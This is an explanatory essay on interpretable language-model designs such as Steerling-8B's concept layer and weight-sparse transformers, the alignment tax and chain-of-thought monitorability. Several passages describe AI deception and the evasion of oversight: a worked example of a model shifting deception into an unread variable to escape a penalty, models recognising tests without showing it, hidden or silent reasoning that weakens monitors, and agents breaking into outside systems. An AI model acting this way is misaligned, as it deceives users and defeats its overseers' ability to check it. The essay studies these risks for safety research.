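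$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

This sum is always exact because the residual is whatever remains of $h$, so its exactness isn't evidence that any concept means what its name suggests. Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 6, made up of 2 from known concepts, 3 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual. If someone replaced the known concepts' directions with random numbers, the known part might become −4. The residual would then become 7, and the total would still be 6.

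The sum predicts how the score changes when someone removes a concept, but only because the residual keeps its old value. Recalculating the residual after the edit would cancel the change.

The same algebra makes a small loss of capability less surprising. As long as the model keeps the residual, its output layer receives exactly $h$, as it would in a black box. Training with the concept module can still lower performance, since it adds other objectives and sometimes drops the residual. But the module doesn't force the model to predict from concepts alone, so a small loss of performance doesn't show that concepts are enough to generate text.

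### How much of the answer is named?

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a token's score as

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

The average was 0.876 after the main training stages and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions. Guide Labs' earlier announcement, *Steerling-8B*, puts the share at over 84% and argues that the model therefore doesn't rely on the residual alone for its predictions.

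The measure supports a weaker conclusion because it ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative. Suppose known concepts add 6 points to a token's score, unknown concepts subtract 6, and the residual adds 3. The final score is 3, the same as the residual's contribution, but the concepts' share is 12/15, or 80%. A high average share makes it unlikely that the residual accounts for all the predictions, but it doesn't show how often the residual determines which token scores highest. Debot and Marra's test, which removes the residual and counts the answers that change, would measure that directly.

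The 0.876 share also counts unknown concepts, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the known ones, which could supply most of it or very little. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how the company interprets an unknown concept after training, by finding the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. The resulting name is a post-hoc guess, even though the concept itself is part of the model's computation.

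The unknown concepts are also not fully separate, because Madsen and colleagues save memory by building all 101,196 of the concepts' directions from 256 shared ones. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method lowered the concepts' share from about 0.90 to 0.80, as the model relied more on the residual.

Madsen and colleagues then tried removing the residual altogether, so that every score came from known and unknown concepts. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Its prediction loss was also clearly higher from the start of training, and they kept the residual.

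This result is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier claims. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a design in which only known and unknown concepts reach the output layer. They report that its benchmark scores almost matched those of ordinary models at every size, and call interpretability a "fixed tax". The results possibly differ because the later trial had only 256 shared directions for its unknown concepts. With more directions, the unknown concepts could carry most of what the residual carries now, which would recover performance without making the model's answers easier to read.

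### Do the names fit?

To produce the known concepts, a language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, software grouped similar tags, and a language model named each group. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people found a recognizable concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

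This is good evidence that many of the names describe real patterns in text, but it doesn't test whether the trained model's variables detect those patterns. Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, which measures how far the model's estimates are from the labels. This is very little evidence of how well the model detects concepts, because the loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. Passages in one of their tests had about eight concepts each. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also have a loss of just over 0.002.

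A third measure is how well the tokens that each concept promotes in the output match the concept's name. A language model rated this match 3.77 out of 5 on average, where 4 means that most tokens fit, with minor noise, and 3 means that many are off topic. The typical concept therefore promotes roughly the right tokens.

To keep the concepts matched to their names, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's concept estimates with the labels during the first stage of training, at first always and later half of the time. When they let this replacement fade to zero in a smaller trial, the alignment rating reached only about 2.6 instead of 3.7, but capability scores hardly changed. Training a model to predict text can therefore weaken the match between its concepts and their names with little effect on benchmark scores, as leakage does in image classifiers.

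### What the scaling fits can support

To estimate how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller left-to-right and diffusion models, each type with and without the module. They fitted the lowest loss $L$ at each compute budget $C$ with the formula $L = a\,C^{\alpha}$. An exponent $\alpha$ of −0.060 means that doubling the compute reduces the loss by about 4%. A second formula estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters.

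| Kind of model | Exponent | Remaining loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

These fits make the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. Madsen and colleagues point out that the concept list is equally long at every model size, so the concept module takes up most of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling. It therefore handicaps the smallest models most. Taken literally, the fits predict that the module would eventually make large models better than black boxes, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim this.

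The paper concludes that readability adds a small, fixed amount to the loss. The fits are consistent with that but can't establish it, because the intervals for the remaining loss are wide and the bias from small models affects the comparison that matters. The paper plots the losses but doesn't state the gap at equal compute as a number, so there is no reliable figure for the added loss even at small scale. The concept models in the fits also cover only a 31-fold range of compute, and Steerling used about 250 times more than the largest of them.

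Steerling is a partial test of the extrapolation. The better of two fits predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. On the fitted curves for diffusion models, reducing the loss by that difference of 0.11 takes roughly twice the compute. This result shows how well the readable models' loss can be predicted. It doesn't show how much lower a black box's loss would have been, because nobody trained the same 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module.

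Madsen and colleagues also report that readability improves with scale. The evidence is weakest for the separation of known and unknown concepts, which they measure with a penalty that rises when the two carry overlapping information. Steerling's penalty was 1.55, which they present as better than expected because a fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16. A second fit, which accounts for model size and amount of data and matches the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. By that standard, Steerling's known and unknown concepts overlap far more than expected.

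The module is now a small part of the model, but Madsen and colleagues hope to extend it to millions of concepts. In its present form, it needs two lists of 4,096 numbers for each known concept, one to detect the concept and one to represent it. A million known concepts would therefore need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model.

### Benchmarks against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with two to 16 times more compute. Steerling's average score over seven benchmarks is about 10% below that of the other models. The third column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives averages after the models were trained to follow instructions, on six benchmarks that partly overlap with the original seven.

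| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Without GSM8K | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Its score there rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during a second training stage with much more mathematics, so the lead may reflect the choice of training data. Steerling falls further behind most of the other models after instruction training. LLaDA is probably the closest comparison, because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and Madsen and colleagues based their instruction training on its method. LLaDA leads Steerling by 10 points before instruction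 training and by 21 points after.

These gaps don't measure the capability tax either. The other models had more compute and different data, and some of Steerling's weaknesses had nothing to do with concepts. Late in the first stage, training masked so many tokens that the model had little context left to learn from, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Masking fewer tokens and improving the data in the second stage raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%. The benchmarks show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but a fair estimate of the tax would require comparing it with a black-box model that had the same data, compute and training mistakes.

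### Concepts that stopped responding

Some problems with the concept module appeared at full scale but not in Madsen and colleagues' small trials. In the last third of the first stage, known and unknown concepts began to carry overlapping information. The researchers attribute this to the heavy masking and the growing use of the model's own concept estimates in place of labels. The second stage reduced the overlap penalty from 1.91 to 1.55, but instruction training raised it to 2.86, the highest of the three. When known and unknown concepts carry the same information, the model's explanation may attribute a known concept's effect to an unknown one.

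Madsen and colleagues also could not reliably steer a late version of the model. For each of 72 random concepts, they added the concept's direction to the features in several layers. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, prompt describes the concept | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
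| First stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more noticeable than a written request did, but produced much worse text. About a third of the less common concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had not included the kind of changes steering makes, so steering failed the validity condition even though the concepts were part of the computation.

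The second stage introduced two training goals, which rewarded the model for activating the concept whose direction had been added and for producing words associated with that concept. This improved steering without lowering benchmark scores in a smaller trial. However, the combined score after the second stage was no better than the earlier model's score with a simple prompt.

The improvement is useful for controlling the model, but it doesn't confirm that the explanations are faithful. Steering changes the features before they reach the concept module, and later layers can transform the change in ways that the final sum doesn't describe. A model that has learned to write about football when someone adds the "football" direction may still use other information when it writes about football without steering.

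### Making the network itself readable

A concept module describes only the last step of the computation and leaves the 32 layers before it unexplained. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their definition of interpretability doesn't make the entire model understandable. OpenAI researchers tried to make the inner layers readable too, using weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are set to zero.

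To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections, so a more complete explanation is also longer. When they instead deleted the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance dropped severely, which suggests that the network had no other adequate way to do the task. This is stronger evidence of causal faithfulness than Steerling's exact sum, because deleting the circuit could have left performance intact.

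A sparse network exposes its mechanism, but its circuits don't come with names, so a person has to work out what each part does after training and can get it wrong. Steerling starts with named concepts, but most of its mechanism remains uninterpreted.

The other difference is the compute needed for training. Steerling's first training stage took 21 days on 320 graphics processors. Gao and colleagues found that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar capability. At that ratio, the same processors would need between six and 57 years to train a sparse model about as capable as Steerling.

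Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse networks without replacing ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' internal features. Training rewarded good text prediction even when the computation used some layers from each model. A sparse circuit could then help explain the dense model, but the explanation would be post-hoc and would hold only where the two models compute an answer in the same way.

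A connection can contribute differently to different circuits, so its role in one task doesn't explain what it does in others. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single connections have a meaning that a person can state. It covers the OpenAI team's coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero connections in the sparse models passed the tests, far more than in the dense ones.

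Including the connections that are zero makes the share of explained parameters look even higher, but these need no explanation because they do nothing. Understanding single connections is only a start, because an answer depends on many of them acting together. As with the maze trees, a person may be able to read every part without being able to check what the whole model will do.

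## Can alignment be built into a model's architecture?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers mostly align language models through training, by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones, and then test them. In both steps they judge a model by its behavior, so a model that behaves well only when someone is checking could pass. Building alignment into the architecture would add another safeguard, because the model would have to make its decisions using variables that people can read and change.

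### What people can do with a readable variable

When the designers removed the opponent from the Pong agent's list of objects, the agent stopped using the opponent's paddle to track the ball, and its reward did not fall. With a black-box agent, they would have had to train it on altered games and hope that it learned to follow the ball instead.

A similar repair is possible in a language model that scores each word by adding up the contributions of its concepts. Suppose a chatbot that gives financial advice is about to describe a profit as "guaranteed". That word scores 5, with 2 points from the concept "investment returns", 2 from "sales pitch" and 1 from everything else. The runner-up, "possible", scores 4, with no points from "sales pitch". If the developers remove "sales pitch", the score of "guaranteed" falls to 3 and the chatbot writes "possible". They can calculate this effect before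 they make the change, which they couldn't do if they retrained the model on better examples instead.

Madsen and colleagues describe a full repair process for Steerling-8B. A developer traces a bad output to the concepts and prompt words that contributed to it, looks up training passages that the model represents in a similar way, and strengthens or weakens a concept without retraining. The passages found this way didn't necessarily cause the output.

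They also argue that this kind of explanation carries over from one model to the next. Two ordinary networks can be equally accurate but work differently inside, so auditors may have to start again after every training run. Models trained with the same concept list at least share a vocabulary. Auditors would still have to check that each variable matches its name in the new model.

### Where a readable layer can fall short

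Most of a model's computation takes place in the encoder, before the readable layer, and nobody reads it. A defender of the approach could reply that this doesn't matter as long as everything the encoder passes on can be inspected in the readable layer. This defense holds if the layer is narrow and its variables mean what their names say. The Go agent in *Prism* passes on only a cluster number, one of 64, so very little can escape the notice of someone who knows what the clusters mean.

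The reply is weaker for language models because the inspection covers one token at a time, and a harmful plan may extend over thousands of tokens that each look ordinary. If a model wrote a program with a deliberate flaw, its concept readings might show only programming topics, while the plan connecting the steps stayed in layers that the readings don't cover.

The list of concepts may also lack the ones that matter most, such as an intent to deceive. Madsen and colleagues derived Steerling's concepts from tags that a language model gave to passages of text. For web pages, the tags covered each passage's topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A "deception" concept built from such tags would respond to passages about fraud or spies. When a model is itself deceiving someone, its text may look honest, and a labeler given only that text would mark the concept as absent.

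Developers could get better labels by deliberately training a model to deceive, since they would then know which of its answers were lies. But a concept learned from those labels might not detect deception in a model that learned to deceive by accident. As long as a model keeps a residual, as Steerling does, anything missing from the list of concepts can still affect its answers.

Even a concept that works at first can stop working if developers train against it. Suppose $d$ is 1 when a model is about to deceive someone and 0 otherwise. The model has a readable variable $c$ and an unread variable $r$, and its tendency to give the deceptive answer is

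$$s = a\,c + b\,r.$$

At first $c = d$, $r = 0$ and $a = 3$, so the readable variable reveals every deception. The developers now add a penalty of $\lambda c^2$ to the training loss. The model can avoid this penalty by no longer deceiving anyone, as the developers intend, or by moving to $c = 0$, $r = d$ and $b = 3$, which leaves its answers unchanged. If deceptive answers earn more reward, training favors the second solution, and the model continues to deceive people while the readable variable no longer shows it.

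It helps to use the reading only as a check and never as a training target, but concept variables can leak other information even when nobody penalizes them. They can also drift from the concepts they are named after with hardly any change in benchmark scores, as happened in one of Madsen and colleagues' trials.

A harder problem is that a model's information doesn't determine its aims. A chatbot with a high value for the variable "user is anxious" might use that information to comfort the user or to sell them something. In a small agent, tracing how a variable affects the action can reveal the aim. For example, a decision tree showed that one agent was heading for a fixed place in the grid, not for the goal square. With a language model, developers could raise or lower the variable in many conversations and compare the replies. This would give evidence about the chatbot's aims but wouldn't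 be conclusive, because a goal is a pattern of behavior across situations, including ones that nobody has tested.

Readable variables can be useful despite these objections, but because of them, a developer who adopts such variables still has to test the model, in addition to accepting any loss of capability from the design.

### The alignment tax

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped popularize the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of the best unaligned alternative. He distinguished between reducing the tax, a research problem, and getting developers to accept it, a mostly political one. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the term for lost performance and tried to measure it. They found that modest interventions, such as a prompt that shows a model how to be helpful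 and honest, did not make large models less capable.

Any capability a model loses by having a readable design would be part of its alignment tax. Gao, Meng and colleagues write that concept layers carry an alignment tax because tying a model's variables to human concepts may limit what the model can express or require more labels.

A small tax can have a large effect when developers compete. Suppose two companies sell similar models, and each can build an ordinary or a readable one. Each earns 10 if both build ordinary models and 9.5 if both build readable ones, so the direct cost of readability is only 0.5. But if only one company builds a readable model, many of its customers leave for the rival's slightly better model, and it earns 6 while the rival earns 13. Suppose also that every ordinary model on the market costs each company 3 in expected damage from accidents and lost public trust.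 The table shows each company's earnings after subtracting this damage.

| | Rival builds an ordinary model | Rival builds a readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds an ordinary model | 4 | 10 |
| Company builds a readable model | 3 | 9.5 |

The company does better with an ordinary model whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both end up with 4 when they could each have had 9.5. The numbers are invented, and real customers may be slower to switch or prefer a model they can check. Participants in the *HIVE* study, for example, wanted several points of extra accuracy before giving up explanations.

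A rule that bound both companies would leave only the direct loss of 0.5. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) lend some support to such a rule in *Suspicious Minds*. Writing after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, they argue that developers must not gain capability by making their models harder for people to scrutinize.

### Which costs would put developers off?

For large language models, compute is the clearest deterrent. Sparse networks need at least a hundred times as much of it as comparable dense ones, and no company competing at the frontier could absorb that increase.

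Labels are expensive too, but they are mostly a one-time expense, and several companies could split it by sharing a labeled collection of text. Madsen and colleagues expect the added parameters to make up less than 1% of the model at the largest scales if the concept module keeps its present form.

Losses of one to three points on bird photographs, or of less than 1% in simulated driving, would probably deter few developers on their own. But a loss of the same size can be unacceptable when one kind of error is much worse than another. Few hospitals would accept a model that missed more cases of retinal disease, as Proto-BagNet did, in return for a better explanation.

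How much capability Steerling gives up is unknown because there is no matched black-box model to compare it with. That uncertainty is itself a deterrent, since a company about to spend a large sum on a training run may treat an unknown loss of capability much like a large one.

Competition could also weaken the readable designs that companies do adopt. A developer under pressure can restore benchmark scores by letting more information bypass the concepts, while the product still displays its list of concepts. Customers would not notice unless somebody measured how many answers depend on the information that bypasses the list. Requiring a readable layer would therefore achieve little unless developers also had to report that number.

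### Reading ordinary models after training

Developers can avoid most of these drawbacks by training the strongest model they can and interpreting it afterward. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so a network need not organize its features into meaningful parts or respond sensibly when part of its input is missing. Post-hoc methods therefore look for structure that may not exist.

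They support this by pointing to faults in the main methods. Probes can find information even in randomized features, which no network has learned to use. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different sets of features, and random versions do as well as trained ones on some tests. Gradient-based methods measure the effect of a tiny change in part of the input, while people usually want to know what would happen if that part were removed. Suppose a word with strength $x$ contributes $\min(x, 1)$ points to a score, and its strength is 3. A tiny change in $x$ has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but removing the word lowers the score by one point.

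Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed but object that nothing guarantees it. However, their own design guarantees only the arithmetic, and the names given to a model's parts need testing in either approach. Gao, Meng and colleagues add that some post-hoc methods test causes by changing a network's internal parts and observing the output. These methods reliably explain small pieces of a model, but those explanations are hard to combine into an account of the whole.

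Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks already have readable parts. In his view, most concepts that share a neuron are related, whereas many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the units he examined have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

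Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an old image network. Cammarata applied improvements that engineers had later introduced to help deep networks learn, without changing the network's size or training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds up, some architectural changes make a network more readable without reducing its capability, even though engineers didn't design them for that purpose.

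Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. As with sparse networks, making the parts readable would not be enough to make the whole model easy to check.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

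One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives a list of internal features $h$ and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the features:

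$$h \;\to\; V(h) \;\to\; R(V(h)) \approx h.$$

Training rewards both copies when the recovered features are close to the originals. Features are harder to recover from a description that leaves out something important, so training should make the descriptions more informative. It did in tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

The method can reveal things that nobody specified in advance. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested without this appearing in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, auditors using this method did better than those using the alternatives.

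However, the description is also a bottleneck and can have the same weakness as a concept layer. Training rewards it only for helping the reconstructor, not for being true or easy to understand. The wording could therefore carry information that a human reader misses, and a false statement could survive if it didn't harm the reconstruction. Even an accurate description, like a probe, shows only what information is in the features, not that the model used it.

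A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, applies a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results from an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

For now, post-hoc methods have a practical advantage because developers can apply them to the strongest existing models without making them less capable. However, the tools take work to build and run, and people may trust a wrong explanation. A readable layer offers more direct control, but only over the part of the computation that passes through it. The two approaches can also be combined, since post-hoc descriptions in natural language could help people examine the encoder and residual, which a concept layer does not make readable.

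### Written reasoning as a readable channel

Many language models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both people and a second model acting as a monitor can read it. This text became informative without anyone designing it as a bottleneck, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token and can use what it has already written as working memory for longer problems.

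OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. The underlying study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behavior it catches by the share of harmless behavior it lets through. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad behavior and lets through 80% of the harmless behavior scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, while one that raises the alarm every time scores zero. By this standard, the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

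That result also indicates that keeping reasoning readable can carry an alignment tax, meaning that the developer pays more for the same performance. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The two can be equally capable, and the smaller one is easier to monitor, but it needs more total compute to produce its answers.

Written reasoning lacks the guarantee that a strict bottleneck provides. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't tie the text to the computation behind the answer, so a model can write a plausible argument and reach its answer in another way. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but they warn that its usefulness for monitoring might be fragile and urge developers to consider how their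 decisions would affect it.

Their concern appears to have been justified. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, since the text may then omit the steps that mattered. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains when asked. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on text produced by other models could both increase control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect indicators, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

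The finding about control is a change from earlier in 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that training after the initial stage reduced that control. The effect of such training probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found the same general trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with about six minutes for the best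 earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over very long texts.

These tests measure what models can do, not how often they do it. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently may still write out its reasoning in ordinary use, and AISI gave explicit instructions in the tests of control. The results do weaken the once-reliable argument that a model had to write down its reasoning to do anything difficult. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the trend as urgent because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended. Lindsey cites it as one reason for Anthropic's work on reading internal activity directly.

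Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It increases the mutual information $I(r; y)$ between the reasoning $r$ and the output $y$, which researchers also use to measure leakage. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In models they had not altered this way, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

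A high value of $I(r; y)$ doesn't guarantee that people can understand the reasoning, just as a leaky concept value can be informative without matching its name. The better monitoring results suggest that at least some of the added information was readable. It's unclear whether the method would keep working as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

Architecture also affects chain-of-thought monitoring. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes make a model better at reasoning without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives the example of looped networks, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design. A developer could build a modest form of oversight into the architecture by declining to use such designs.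 This would require no list of concepts and no labels, but the developer would have to compete with companies that used the designs and gained the extra capability.
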